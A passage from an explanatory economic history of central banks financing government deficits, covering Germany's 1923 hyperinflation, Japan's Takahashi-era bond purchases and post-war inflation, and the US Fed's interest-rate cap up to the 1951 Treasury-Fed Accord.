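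The Reichsbank also lent cheaply to business, keeping its interest rate at 5 percent a year until the summer of 1922. A firm that borrowed at that rate in June and repaid in September returned only about a quarter of the purchasing power it had received.

In January 1923 France occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, after Germany missed a coal delivery it owed as reparations. The German government paid workers and businesses there to stop working, and raised the money by discounting still more bills. By October it was paying for almost all its spending with new notes. The figures below come from Sargent's table of wholesale prices.

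| Month | Change in prices from the month before | Price of goods that cost 1 mark in July 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1920 | +34% | 17 marks |
| May 1921 | −2% | 13 marks |
| July 1922 | +45% | 103 marks |
| January 1923 | +89% | 2,800 marks |
| March 1923 | −17% | 4,900 marks |
| July 1923 | +286% | 76,000 marks |
| August 1923 | +1,160% | 950,000 marks |
| October 1923 | +29,500% | 7.2 billion marks |
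| November 1923 | +10,100% | 730 billion marks |
| December 1923 | +74% | 1.3 trillion marks |
| January 1924 | −7% | 1.2 trillion marks |

In October 1923, prices doubled about every four days. More than 130 printing firms and 30 paper mills supplied the notes, and over 99 percent of the Reichsbank notes in circulation at the end of October were less than 30 days old.

Mistaken theories made it easier for the Reichsbank to keep printing money. Humphrey, in *Eliminating Runaway Inflation*, lists several, including the belief that the real value of the money stock, rather than the number of marks, shows whether there is too much money. Between January 1922 and August 1923, wholesale prices rose 25,723-fold and the notes in circulation only 5,748-fold, so all the notes together bought 78 percent less than before. This happened because people were deliberately holding as few marks as they could,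 but the Reichsbank saw it as a shortage of money.

### Cagan's limit on what printing can raise

The economist Phillip Cagan turned this flight from money into a model in 1956. He studied seven hyperinflations, which he defined as beginning in the month when prices rise by more than 50 percent. In Germany this happened in August 1922. His formula for the real money that people want to hold, meaning money measured by what it buys, is:

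M/P = C × e^(−α × πᵉ)

M is the quantity of money, P the price level and πᵉ the inflation rate that people expect. C is how much money they would hold if they expected stable prices, and α measures how strongly they respond to expected inflation. Money loses purchasing power as prices rise, so people hold less of it when they expect higher inflation.

If inflation stays at a steady rate π, people come to expect it, and money has to grow at the same rate. Seigniorage is then that rate times the real money stock:

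seigniorage = π × C × e^(−α × π)

When π rises, the government collects more on each mark that people hold, but people hold fewer marks. The first effect is larger at low inflation and the second at high inflation. Revenue is highest where the two balance, at π = 1/α.

For Germany, Cagan estimated 1/α, the inflation rate that raises the most revenue, at 0.183 a month, which compounds to a price rise of about 20 percent a month. At that rate people would hold 37 percent of the money they would want at stable prices. In 1913 cash in circulation equalled about 12.7 percent of national product. If Germans had still wanted that much at stable prices, the government could have collected at most 12 × 0.183 × 0.37 × 12.7, or about 10 percent of national product, a year by printing money. That is about half of the 20-point gap between the pre-war tax burden and what post-war spending required.

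German inflation averaged 322 percent a month, far above the rate thought to bring the government the most revenue from printing money. All seven of Cagan's cases show the same pattern, and Benati, an economist at the University of Bern, writes that later research has mostly accepted this finding. Why would a government print so much money that it collected less revenue?

One answer is that people need time to revise their expectations. Suppose they expect 20 percent inflation a month and hold money accordingly, and the government suddenly starts increasing the money stock by 50 percent a month. Until they notice, it collects more than twice the supposed maximum from steady inflation. Once they notice, they hold less money, and the government has to print even faster to buy the same amount. A government that needs more than the steady maximum therefore has to keep surprising people, which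 makes inflation accelerate.

The estimate may also be wrong. Sargent (1976), in *The Demand for Money During Hyperinflations Under Rational Expectations*, showed that Cagan's statistical method can give a biased α when inflation also drives money creation, as it does if the government tries to buy a fixed quantity of goods. His own method produced very uncertain estimates, so the 20 percent figure is not reliable as a precise number.

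Cagan's formula also guarantees that revenue peaks at some inflation rate. If money holdings instead shrank by, say, 5 percent for every 10 percent rise in the inflation rate (from 20 to 22 percent, for example), revenue would keep rising with inflation. Such a formula fits some hyperinflations better, but each further increase in revenue takes a much larger increase in inflation, so printing still has a practical limit.

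### What delay did to taxes

Inflation reduced ordinary revenue at the same time. Governments usually calculate a tax on past income or sales and collect it some time later, in a fixed sum of money. If prices rise by π a month (as an ordinary percentage) and payment comes n months later, the tax is worth only this share of its original value:

1 / (1 + π)ⁿ

Economists call this loss the Olivera-Tanzi effect, after Julio Olivera and Vito Tanzi. With a three-month delay in collection, the government loses 6 percent of a tax's real value if inflation is 2 percent a month, and 42 percent if it is 20 percent a month. In October 1923, a one-month delay left only a third of one percent of the tax's real value. Sargent adds that German officials kept underestimating future inflation when they set taxes, and that taxpayers had a strong reason to pay late. The loss of the Ruhr also cut receipts.

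The next table combines the two effects. It uses Cagan's formula for Germany, the pre-war money stock and the pre-war tax burden of 15 percent of national income, and assumes that all taxes arrive three months late. The amounts are annual rates as a percentage of national income.

| Monthly inflation | Real money held (stable prices = 100) | Seigniorage | Real tax revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
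| 0% | 100 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 5% | 77 | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| 12% | 54 | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| 20% | 37 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 50% | 11 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 322% | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Total revenue peaks at about 12 percent inflation a month, well below Cagan's 20 percent. At 50 percent a month, the government collects less than it would from taxes alone with stable prices. No row in the table comes near 35 percent of national income. The exact numbers depend on rough assumptions, especially the three months, but printing money could not steadily finance a deficit that large.

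Kiguel and Liviatan (1995), in *Stopping Three Big Inflations*, confirm that this effect made tax revenue collapse in the classic hyperinflations, though Argentina and Brazil later limited the damage. A government can do so by collecting taxes sooner or linking tax bills to a price index.

### How the inflation stopped

On 15 October 1923 the German government decreed a new currency, the rentenmark, worth 1 trillion paper marks, and a new institution, the Rentenbank, to issue it. The decree limited the total issue to 3.2 billion rentenmarks and lending to the government to 1.2 billion. A month later the Reichsbank stopped discounting treasury bills. In December the government tested the lending limit, and the Rentenbank's managers made clear that they would keep to it. December's deficit was 335 million, so at that pace the full 1.2 billion would have lasted less than four months.

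The government also cut costs. A decree of 27 October reduced the number of government employees by 25 percent. In 1923 and 1924 the railways dismissed 180,000 people and the post office dismissed 65,000. The Allies temporarily suspended reparations. Ordinary revenue rose from 68 million gold marks in November to 334 million in December and 521 million in January, when the budget showed a surplus. Over the first ten months of 1924 the surplus was about 640 million.

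Prices stopped rising in late November. At the new exchange rate, the central government's debt of 135 billion marks from December 1918 was worth less than 14 rentenmark pfennigs. The savers who had bought war loans therefore paid much of the cost of the war. Firms with large debts gained. Brunnermeier, Correia and colleagues found in *The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German (Hyper) Inflation* (2025) that companies that owed more when the inflation began had lower interest costs, higher share values relative to other firms, and more employees while it lasted.

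### Whether a credible budget ended it

Sargent argues that the change of currency unit was cosmetic. In his view, people had expected inflation because the government seemed set to run deficits and print money indefinitely. Once it committed to funding itself with taxes and ordinary loans, they had no reason to expect more inflation, and prices stopped rising at once. He found that Austria, Hungary and Poland had also combined a balanced budget with a central bank that refused to lend to the government.

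His best evidence is that the quantity of money kept growing fast after the inflation ended, while prices rose only 12 percent between January and December 1924. The new notes paid for commercial bills, which firms would repay, rather than treasury bills that nobody expected taxes to redeem. Cagan's model also fits this evidence. When people stopped expecting inflation, they wanted to hold far more money, and the Reichsbank could supply it without restarting the inflation. The government had exhausted this demand during the inflation.

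The main criticism is that Sargent makes the ending look more deliberate and less painful than it was. Dornbusch, in *Stopping Hyperinflation*, calls the stabilisation a "diffuse, accidental matter" in which exchange rate policy played a key role. Interest rates were extremely high while the mark was rising on the free market, so people who had bet on its fall lost heavily and stopped selling it. James stresses the recession and unemployment that followed, and the foreign loan that came with a new reparations schedule under the Dawes Plan of 1924.

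The loan came months after prices had stopped rising, so it can't explain why the inflation ended, though it can explain why the stabilisation lasted. It is harder to judge how much the stabilisation hurt output. Production per person in 1924 was 10 percent lower than in 1922 but 43 percent higher than in 1923, which the Ruhr occupation had made an unusually bad year.

Revenue grew nearly eightfold in two months, too fast for new taxes and dismissals to be the whole explanation. Once prices stopped rising, taxes kept their value between assessment and payment, so stable money was partly a cause of the balanced budget and not only a result of it. Sargent's main point still holds, because the limit on credit came first, when the budget was still far from balance. But the government needed prices to stabilise quickly, or it could not have kept its promise to stay within the limit.

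### Hungary and Zimbabwe

Two later hyperinflations also followed a collapse in output, which shrank both the tax base and the supply of goods. The Second World War destroyed much of Hungary's industry and transport. Output in 1945-46 was roughly half its pre-war level, and the government owed reparations to the Soviet Union. Cagan estimated that revenue from printing money would have peaked at inflation of 32 percent a month, but actual inflation averaged 19,800 percent a month. Hungary replaced its currency in August 1946 and reformed its budget at the same time. Zimbabwe's economy shrank by more than a third in the decade to 2008, after the government's seizure of commercial farms disrupted agriculture and exports. Its central bank paid for much of the government's spending. Estimates of money demand there suggest that inflation stayed below the revenue-maximising rate until about March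 2008, so the early stages of a hyperinflation don't require inflation above that rate. By November prices were doubling about every day, and in early 2009 Zimbabwe replaced its own currency with foreign ones, mainly the US dollar and the South African rand.

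## Japan, 1931 to 1949: central bank financing that ended a deflation and then escaped control

The Bank of Japan began buying bonds from its government in 1932, just after prices had fallen by more than 10 percent a year for two years. Germany's central bank, by contrast, had financed deficits while prices were already rising. For three years the Bank of Japan limited the amount of new money by reselling the bonds to banks. By 1949, a dollar cost about 70 times as many yen as in late 1932.

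### The deflation and the end of gold

Japan had stopped exchanging yen for gold in 1917. In January 1930 a Minseito party government returned to gold at the old exchange rate, after pushing up the yen and cutting public spending in preparation. The world depression had just begun, and Japan's GDP fell by 7.9 percent that year. Japan's deflation started with a slump, unlike the deflation in the United States after the Civil War, when output grew while prices fell.

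Britain left the gold standard in September 1931. Investors expected Japan to follow, and Japanese banks bought dollars in anticipation. The Bank of Japan raised interest rates twice to keep money in the country. In December the cabinet collapsed over whether to form a coalition, and the rival Seiyukai party took power. Its finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, immediately took Japan off gold.

The yen fell by 16 percent against the dollar in three days. Within a year it had fallen by 54 percent against the currencies of Japan's main trading partners. By December 1932, 100 yen was worth less than 20 dollars, and Takahashi was hinting at exchange controls to stop the decline.

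### How the Bank of Japan bought and resold the bonds

Takahashi increased spending, much of it for the army's campaign in Manchuria, and avoided raising taxes. The government would normally have sold bonds through a syndicate of large banks, but it could no longer do so. The syndicate had last bought a new issue in 1928, and the dollar purchases of 1931 then badly damaged relations between the authorities and its leading members, the Mitsui, Mitsubishi and Sumitomo banks. *高橋財政期の国債消化力とは何だったのか* ("What was the capacity to absorb government bonds in the Takahashi period?"; Sato, 2015) covers the syndicate's history.

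Takahashi first mentioned selling bonds directly to the central bank in March 1932, according to *Did Korekiyo Takahashi save Japan* (2014), a blog post that draws on the economic historian Masato Shizume. In June the government raised the limit on banknotes without gold backing from 120 million yen to 1 billion, and on 25 November the Bank of Japan began buying the bonds. *Policy Debates on Public Finance*, a study of the archives of the finance ministry and the Bank, found that the Bank agreed willingly, confident that it could control the money supply by reselling the bonds. This contradicts the usual account, in which Takahashi forced the purchases on the Bank.

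Suppose the Bank of Japan bought 100 million yen of bonds from the government and the treasury spent the money on uniforms. The manufacturer deposited its payment, and its bank gained 100 million in deposits and 100 million in reserves. Few firms wanted loans in a depression, so the bank used the reserves to buy the bonds from the Bank of Japan. That purchase cancelled the reserves and left the government owing the money to a commercial bank, as if it had sold the bonds there directly. The manufacturer still had its deposit, so the public held more money than before.

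The table gives Sato's figures in millions of yen, totalled by calendar year, alongside growth in real gross national product (GNP), a measure close to GDP. The first column covers bonds sold directly to the Bank of Japan or to other official buyers, mainly a government fund that invested post office savings. It is a rough guide to the deficit in the early years, but from 1934 it also includes bonds that replaced old ones.

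| Year | Bonds issued | Bought by the Bank | Resold by the Bank | Syndicate banks' share of resales | Real GNP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 (from November) | 200 | 200 | 16 | 31% | 4.4% (full year) |
| 1933 | 1,215 | 1,115 | 843 | 46% | 10.1% |
| 1934 | 916 | 701 | 928 | 38% | 8.7% |
| 1935 | 1,048 | 751 | 699 | 30% | 5.4% |
| 1936 | 3,059 | 1,581 | 812 | 20% | 2.2% |
| 1937 | 1,485 | 1,135 | 688 | 6% | |
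| 1938 (to November) | 3,631 | 2,981 | 3,172 | 20% | |

By the end of 1935 the Bank of Japan had resold 90 percent of the government bonds it had bought, so most of Takahashi's deficit finance was ordinary borrowing that passed through the central bank first, rather than monetisation.

The Bank of Japan's resales of government bonds depended on a handful of buyers. In May 1933 Mitsui alone took 40 million yen of bonds, more than the combined purchases of 17 banks outside the syndicate and five savings banks. Between April 1932 and May 1933 Mitsui's deposits grew by 84 million yen and its holdings of government bonds by about the same amount. The banks correctly expected bond prices to rise, but in a 1933 study the Bank of Japan warned that prices might fall if businesses started wanting loans again. The Bank could sell bonds easily only while private demand for loans was weak.

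### What caused the recovery

Japan recovered earlier than most countries, and prices rose only mildly from 1932 to 1936. In a 2003 speech the future Fed chairman Ben Bernanke said Takahashi had "brilliantly rescued" Japan. Economists disagree about which of his policies caused the recovery.

An early statistical study by the economist Myung Soo Cha (2003) concluded that government spending was the most important cause. Shibamoto and Shizume (2014), in *Exchange Rate Adjustment, Monetary Policy and Fiscal Stimulus in Japan's Escape*, reached a very different answer with monthly data from 1920 to 1936. They measured output by railway freight, and expected inflation by the gap between near and distant prices in commodity futures markets. Their model then divided the movements in output among shocks to each variable. Between October 1931 and May 1934, output rose by 39 percentage points relative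 to its trend:

| Source of the rise in output | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Exchange rate | 17 |
| Expected inflation | 9 |
| Unexpected price changes | 5 |
| Other output shocks | 4 |
| Money supply | 2 |
| Government budget | 2 |

When they removed prices and expected inflation from the model, they got a result like Cha's. They concluded that his model had attributed effects of the falling yen to government spending. Exports also contributed more to growth than government purchases did in the national accounts, accounting for 15 of the 35 percentage points between 1932 and 1936, compared with 5 for government purchases. Part of the military budget went on imported weapons and fuel or on campaigns in China, which did little for Japanese factories.

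Watanabe (2026), in *Exchange Rate Shocks and Their Consequences in Pre-WWII Japan*, gives the devaluation even more credit. He criticises how both earlier studies separated causes from effects, and notes that Shibamoto and Shizume's measure of expectations pointed to inflation in early 1930, when wholesale prices were falling. He instead uses nine occasions between 1922 and 1932 when the yen moved for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy, such as the death of a finance minister. He estimates that the devaluation of December 1931 alone would have produced more growth up to early 1933 than Japan actually had, and suggests the world depression and the Bank's interest rate rises held output back.

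A cheaper yen helped exporters and gave people at home a reason to buy before prices rose. Days after Japan left the gold standard, the department store Mitsukoshi advertised that price rises were inevitable but that it would not raise prices on goods already in stock. On 25 December a newspaper reported that some shoppers were even buying up summer goods.

Watanabe's estimate relies heavily on one event, and his margins of error widen when he leaves out December 1931. People may also have welcomed the new government because they expected it to spend more. He replies that none of the ten business leaders whose views appeared in the press on 13 December predicted more spending, and that spending rose only after an election in February 1932.

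The bond purchases probably did not start the recovery, because by the time they began in November 1932, output had been rising for about a year and the yen had completed most of its fall. The economists Iida and Okada argue that the announcement in March changed expectations well before the Bank bought anything. Shibamoto and Shizume found that money had little effect in 1932 and 1933, though in their simulations output would have been much lower in 1934 and 1935 if the money supply had not grown. The purchases probably helped to sustain the boom. Leaving the gold standard made them possible, because the Bank no longer had to exchange its notes for gold.

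### Why the government did not stop

Central government spending averaged 10.8 percent of GNP in 1932 to 1936, up from 9.0 percent in the previous decade. Military spending rose from 3.2 to 5.4 percent of GNP, while other spending fell slightly as a share of GNP. Once the economy had recovered, Takahashi tried to reduce the deficit by cutting the military budget (The Japan Times, 2016). Rebel army officers assassinated him on 26 February 1936. One officer's trial record describes Takahashi as a representative of the zaibatsu, family-owned conglomerates such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi.

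Sato argues that the market had reached its limit by the end of 1934, when Mitsui stopped buying regularly, and Mitsubishi followed in 1935. That seems too strong, since the Bank still resold 93 percent of what it bought in 1935, and sales in the first two months of 1936 were among the best in a year and a half. The market had become more fragile, but it didn't fail while Takahashi was alive.

The policy of reselling government bonds to the market failed under Finance Minister Takahashi's successors. The Bank of Japan suspended sales of its 4 percent bonds from March to September 1936. Over 1936 and 1937 it resold only 55 percent of its purchases, and in October 1937 an attempt to sell 100 million yen of bonds through the old syndicate failed. Resales recovered in 1938, but about a quarter went to the government's own savings and insurance funds, and post offices sold some to the public.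 Banks and insurers now bought bonds routinely, and their purchases looked less like investment decisions.

In *The Japanese Economy during the Interwar Period*, Shizume argues that easy central bank credit without fiscal rules led to the loss of budget discipline. His later book, *The Japanese Economy During the Great Depression*, also stresses that civilians had no effective control over military spending. The lack of civilian control may have mattered more. The American and German governments both found ways to pay for wars they had decided to fight, and officers who would kill a finance minister over the budget would probably not have accepted a refusal from bondholders. But if the government had needed to sell its bonds to private banks, the interest rate would have shown it in 1936 how little the banks wanted them.

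### War finance and the inflation after 1945

Japan lost access to foreign loans and then faced Allied sanctions, so it had to finance the war from within its empire. *The 'internal financing mechanism' and (hyper)inflation in the wartime Japanese Empire* (Wong, 2025) describes how the state took over civilian savings through government bonds and unbacked paper money. From April 1943 the state also paid military costs in colonial currencies, which began flowing into the home islands in 1944. By then the Bank of Japan was under the most complete form of fiscal dominance.

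The worst inflation came after the surrender. *Difficulties and Challenges* (Suzuki 2017), a history by a former Bank of Japan official, puts real output in fiscal 1946 at 53 percent of its pre-war peak and the money value of output at 14.3 times its pre-war peak, which implies that prices had risen about 27-fold. The government was compensating munitions firms and paying the costs of the occupying army, and the total exceeded what it had spent on the war. Households were also withdrawing their savings and spending them.

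The Bank of Japan bought bonds directly from the government. Its holdings multiplied by 4.9 in 1946 and by 4.2 in 1947, or about twentyfold in two years. It also bought the bonds of a new public lender, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which financed the rebuilding of industry. No bank now had idle deposits with which to buy these bonds from it, as Mitsui once had.

Official wholesale prices rose 4.6-fold in 1946 and 2.7-fold in 1948. Real output grew 8.6 percent in fiscal 1947 and 12.7 percent in fiscal 1948, but the money supply grew much faster. Official price indices left out the black market, so actual inflation was probably higher.

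The United States wanted Japan to manage without American aid, and in 1949 it ordered the Japanese government to balance its budget. The programme is known as the Dodge Line, after Joseph Dodge, the Detroit banker who designed it. The budget for fiscal 1949 had a small surplus, and the Reconstruction Finance Corporation closed. On 25 April the occupation authorities fixed the exchange rate at 360 yen to the dollar.

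Japan's official wholesale prices still rose by 60 percent in 1949, whereas German prices had stopped rising within days of the 1923 reform. The Bank of Japan, trying to prevent a slump, had increased its lending to banks and bought government bonds from private holders. Some of the 1949 rise may also have come from official prices catching up with the black market. The increases in 1946, 1948 and 1949 together raised wholesale prices about twentyfold, not counting 1947, so anyone who held a wartime bond throughout lost at least 95 percent of its purchasing power.

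In 1950 the occupation authorities demanded tight monetary policy as well, and Suzuki thinks this could have caused a severe recession. The Korean War broke out in June, and American military orders gave Japan three years of growth above 10 percent, so it is hard to say how much the stabilisation would have hurt the economy without the war.

### The ban on direct purchases

The Diet, Japan's parliament, had already acted against direct purchases in March 1947, in the middle of the inflation. Article 5 of the *Finance Law* (1947) forbids the government from selling its bonds directly to the Bank of Japan or borrowing from it, except for a "special reason" and up to an amount the Diet approves. Article 4 requires the state to pay its expenses without borrowing, except for public works, investments and loans. Under Article 7, the treasury may borrow from the Bank for a short time to manage its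 cash, but must repay out of the same year's revenue.

The ban didn't end the inflation. The Bank's bond holdings quadrupled in the year the law passed, and it kept buying bonds from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a public corporation whose bonds Article 5 apparently didn't cover. Suzuki dates the end of direct purchases to the balanced budget of 1949, when the government no longer needed the money.

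The Bank still uses this exception. When bonds it owns mature, it can put the proceeds into new government bills, so the treasury does not have to find another lender. The Diet approves these amounts in advance, and Business Insider's *The Bank of Japan has a 'stealth weapon' at its disposal* reports that analysts at Credit Suisse regarded the arrangement as a kind of permanent exception. Article 5 also does not stop the Bank from buying existing bonds from investors, which it did on a very large scale from 2013.

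## The United States, 1942 to 1951: a central bank that capped the government's interest rate

While the Bank of Japan was buying war bonds directly from its government, the Federal Reserve promised instead to buy any Treasury security that investors didn't want to hold, at prices set in advance. The promise kept the government's interest rates low for nine years, more than five of them in peacetime. The Fed escaped the commitment only after a public quarrel with President Harry Truman.

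### The wartime promise

In June 1941 Emanuel Goldenweiser, the Fed's head of research, proposed fixing the long-term interest rate at 2.5 percent for the length of the emergency. The Treasury was about to borrow heavily, and investors who expect rates to rise wait for better terms. With the rate fixed, he argued, nobody would gain by waiting. In the spring of 1942 the Fed agreed to buy unlimited quantities of 13-week Treasury bills at a yield of 3/8 percent and to keep yields on the longest bonds at or below 2.5 percent. The pattern of rates mostly copied that spring's. Garbade (2020), who follows the plan through the minutes of the Fed's policy committee in *Managing the Treasury Yield Curve in the 1940s*, found no sign that anyone had tried to work out which rates would suit a war economy.

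| Security | Fixed yield | Fed's share of the total, late 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| 13-week bills | 3/8% | 75% |
| One-year certificates | 7/8% | 20% |
| Bonds of 10, 16 and about 25 years | 2%, 2¼% and 2½% | under 1% |

Treasury debt rose from $58 billion at the end of 1941 to $276 billion at the end of 1945, while the Fed's holdings rose from $2.25 billion to $24.26 billion. The Fed therefore financed about a tenth of the new debt with new money, and private investors and government trust funds lent the rest. The Fed's purchases added $22 billion to the monetary base, as reserves or banknotes that people withdrew. That was two and a half times the reserves its member banks held at the end of 1938.

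### Why bond sellers controlled the money supply

A bond pays fixed sums, so its yield rises when its price falls. To cap the yield, a central bank has to keep the price from falling below a set level, which means buying from everyone who wants to sell at that price. It therefore can't also choose how many bonds it buys.

Suppose an investor owns a 25-year bond with a face value of $1,000 that pays 2.5 percent, and thinks 3.5 percent would be a fair return. At that yield the bond is worth about $835. If the Fed has promised to pay $1,000, the investor sells, and the Fed adds $1,000 to the reserves of the investor's bank. The Fed can't refuse without breaking its promise, and it can't know how many others will sell the next day. In the 1940s it paid no interest on reserves, so these purchases were much closer to printing money than today's.

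Inflation can make this worse. Rising prices make a 2.5 percent bond less attractive, so more investors sell, the Fed creates more money, and prices rise further. Marriner Eccles, a Fed governor and its former chairman, told Congress in January 1951 that the policy made the banking system "an engine of inflation".

During the war, investors mostly sold bills and kept their bonds because they trusted the Fed to support bond prices. That made a long bond almost as safe as a bill, and it paid more than six times as much. It could also rise in price. An investor who bought a 16-year bond at 2¼ percent owned a 10-year bond six years later. The pattern set the yield on a 10-year bond at 2 percent, so the price would have risen by about 2.2 percent, taking the total return to roughly 2.6 percent a year. Traders called this "playing the pattern of rates". Demand for bonds was so strong that the average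 long-term yield had fallen to 2.33 percent by the end of 1945, well below the cap.

That left the Fed with the bills, which it bought in the market. The Chicago Fed, one of its twelve regional banks, notes that banks often bought securities from the Treasury and immediately resold them to the Fed without profit. These were formally market purchases, but the banks were only intermediaries.

The Fed also lost the ability to add money when it wanted to. In the 1949 recession it bought securities to encourage lending, which pushed the yield on one-year certificates below the agreed 1¼ percent. To bring the yield back up, it had to sell securities, which removed the reserves it had just created.

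### Price controls and two bursts of inflation

Wartime price controls kept inflation down until the government ended them in June 1946. Consumer prices rose by 8½ percent in 1946, 14½ percent in 1947 and 7¾ percent in 1948. The principal and three years' interest on a $1,000 bond paying 2.5 percent could buy about a fifth less in 1948 than $1,000 could in 1945.

Hetzel and Leach, in *The Fiftieth Anniversary of the Treasury-Fed Accord*, explain that people kept such bonds because most Americans still expected prices to fall after a war, as they had after the Civil War and the First World War. They say nobody at the time argued that inflation would push up bond yields by making people expect more inflation. Many also feared that the Depression would return and wanted safe assets. The cap was therefore easy to defend for as long as the public expected prices to fall or stop rising.

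Fed officials shared some of these beliefs. In 1947 the Board of Governors told the directors of the Philadelphia Fed, who wanted the Board to fight inflation, that only "monetary cranks" believed in a simple monetary solution. It also warned that if the Fed raised the government's interest bill, the president would take the matter to Congress and the Fed would lose its freedom of action.

The Fed did free the bill rate. The Treasury objected to the cost, but the Fed held most of the bills and so would receive much of the extra interest. In April 1947 the Fed began paying the Treasury about 90 percent of its profits, which would return most of this money. The Treasury still delayed its consent, and in July the Fed stopped holding the rate at 3/8 percent without it. By December bills yielded 0.95 percent.

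Investors responded by moving back from bonds to bills. Over the next year and a half the Fed bought about $10 billion of bonds to defend the 2.5 percent cap, but it also reduced its holdings of bills by $9 billion. Its combined holdings barely grew, so new purchases can't explain the inflation of 1947 and 1948. Prices rose mainly because people were free to spend the money they had accumulated during the war. But the cap prevented the Fed from withdrawing that money, since it couldn't become a large net seller of bonds while promising to support their price.

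The government ran a primary surplus of 3.6 percent of GDP in fiscal 1947 and 6.3 percent in 1948. The Treasury still wanted low rates because it had to keep refinancing the war debt. A central bank can therefore come under fiscal dominance even when taxes more than cover spending.

Prices fell slightly in 1949, but the Korean War brought a second burst of inflation. After Chinese troops entered the war in late November 1950, shoppers rushed to buy durable goods before shortages and controls returned. From December to February, consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 21 percent. The government froze wages and most prices in January 1951.

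### The quarrel with Truman

Truman believed the government had a moral duty to protect people who had bought its bonds. He had bought Liberty Bonds during the First World War and seen their value fall afterwards. His Treasury secretary, John Snyder, agreed and treated the Fed as a subordinate.

In August 1950 the Fed's policy committee voted to raise the one-year rate from 1¼ to 1⅜ percent. Allan Sproul, president of the New York Fed, said they should inform the Treasury and "not seek instructions". Treasury Secretary Snyder was furious and immediately announced that he would refinance the maturing securities at 1¼ percent, assuming that the Fed would have to give way. The Fed bought his new issue at face value to keep the sale from failing, but sold its other short-term securities at lower prices, which raised market rates as planned. Ralph Leach, a newly hired Fed economist who later co-wrote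 a history of the dispute, had suggested the manoeuvre.

The Chinese intervention made the long-term cap the main issue. Life insurance companies feared that yields would rise above 2.5 percent, so they had reason to sell their bonds to the Fed before that happened. Snyder thought they would stop selling if the Fed promised to hold bond prices where they were. The Fed refused to make an open-ended promise. Truman wrote to its chairman, Thomas McCabe, that if the Fed let bond prices collapse, "that is exactly what Mr. Stalin wants". He expected a wider war and wanted to fix the cost of financing it.

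The dispute became public in less than three weeks:

- On 18 January 1951 Snyder announced in a speech that McCabe had agreed to keep the 2.5 percent rate. McCabe told his colleagues he had agreed to nothing of the kind.
- On 31 January Truman summoned the whole policy committee to the White House, which no president had done before. The committee's own record said that it made no commitment.
- On 1 February the White House announced that the Fed had pledged to support government bonds for as long as the emergency lasted. Truman then released a letter thanking McCabe for this assurance.
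- On 4 February newspapers printed the committee's record of the meeting, which Eccles had given them without asking anyone.

James Vardaman, a Fed governor and an old friend of Truman's, wrote a hostile account that is held in FRASER, the St. Louis Fed's online archive. He complained that Eccles had released a preliminary draft that the Board hadn't approved. Eccles had acted alone, but that doesn't show that Truman received a promise. Hetzel and Leach aren't neutral either, since both worked for the Fed, though they rely heavily on its minutes.

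On 7 February the committee wrote to Truman that the public was paying for its extra spending largely by selling government securities to the Fed. Eccles, who had once blamed government deficits for inflation, now told his colleagues that the Fed was almost solely responsible, because the Treasury had been in surplus. About two weeks later the Fed told the Treasury that it would no longer support the bond market as before. The Treasury had a lot of debt to refinance and needed to end the dispute.

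Snyder was in hospital for an eye operation, so his assistant secretary, William McChesney Martin, negotiated for the Treasury. The agreement, announced on 4 March 1951, is known as the Accord. The published text was a single sentence about financing the government while minimising "monetization of the public debt". Under the agreement, investors could exchange marketable 2.5 percent bonds for 2.75 percent bonds that couldn't be sold, which took the old bonds off the market. Holders who needed cash could convert the new bonds into five-year notes, and the Fed would support the price of these notes with at most $200 million. It spent the whole amount in three days. The Treasury asked for more, and the Fed refused.

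Long-term bonds fell from about 100¾ to about 97 by the second half of the year, a loss of less than 4 percent rather than the collapse Truman had feared.

Truman forced McCabe to resign and appointed Martin in his place, which led many on Wall Street to think the Treasury had recaptured the Fed. Martin defended its independence instead. When he met Truman on a New York street years later, the former president said only "traitor". Truman might have fought longer, but he would have needed support from Congress, and he lost his chance of getting it in April 1951, when his dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur caused an outcry.

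From then until the late 1960s, inflation was rarely much higher than forecasters expected. The Accord was only part of the reason, because Congress had also raised taxes sharply and the price freeze was still in force.

### How the debt ratio fell

The federal debt held by the public fell from 106 percent of GDP in 1946 to 23 percent in 1974. Acalin and Ball (2023), in *Did the U.S. Really Grow Out of Its World War II Debt?*, found that growth, which many economists have credited for the fall, explains less than half of it.

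They recalculated the debt year by year under different assumptions. In one version the government ran no primary surpluses after 1946, although in reality they averaged 1.1 percent of GDP. In another, interest rates were free of two distortions: the wartime cap and surprise inflation, meaning inflation that lenders hadn't expected when they bought their bonds. For the capped years they assumed that lenders would have earned the same real return as in the decade after the Accord, for example 2.5 percent a year on a ten-year bond. For later years they used surveys of expected inflation. The comparison splits the fall of 83 points as follows:

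| Cause | Fall in debt ratio, points of GDP |
|---|---|
| Growth above undistorted interest rates | 32 |
| Surprise inflation and capped rates | 28 |
| Primary surpluses | 17 |
| Surpluses and low rates combined | 6 |
| Total | 83 |

The 6 points arise because, without surpluses, the debt would have been larger and low interest rates would have saved the government more.

Acalin and Ball could not separate the effect of the cap from that of surprise inflation. Nobody surveyed long-term inflation expectations during the war, and price controls make them hard to infer. Much of the gain had come by 1951, when the debt ratio was already more than 20 percentage points lower than it would have been with undistorted rates. Long bonds sold during the war kept their low rates after the Accord, so the government continued to benefit for years.

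In an earlier decomposition, Hall and Sargent measured the whole gap between interest and growth without examining why interest was so low. When Acalin and Ball repeat the decomposition, the gap accounts for 48 points and surpluses for 30. Undistorted rates explain only 12 of the 48. That is lower than the 32 points in the table because the 12 are calculated on the actual debt, which shrank quickly, while the 32 are what growth alone would have achieved on a debt that stayed large.

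Economic growth helped reduce the debt ratio before 1980 but not afterwards. From 1947 to 1979 the economy grew by an average of 3.5 percent a year, while the undistorted real interest rate averaged 2.3 percent. From 1980 to 2022 growth averaged 2.6 percent and the interest rate 2.8 percent. With balanced primary budgets and undistorted rates throughout, the debt ratio would have been 84 percent in 2022, only 22 points below its 1946 level. The calculation assumes that a larger debt wouldn't have raised interest rates or slowed growth, so it probably understates the difference.

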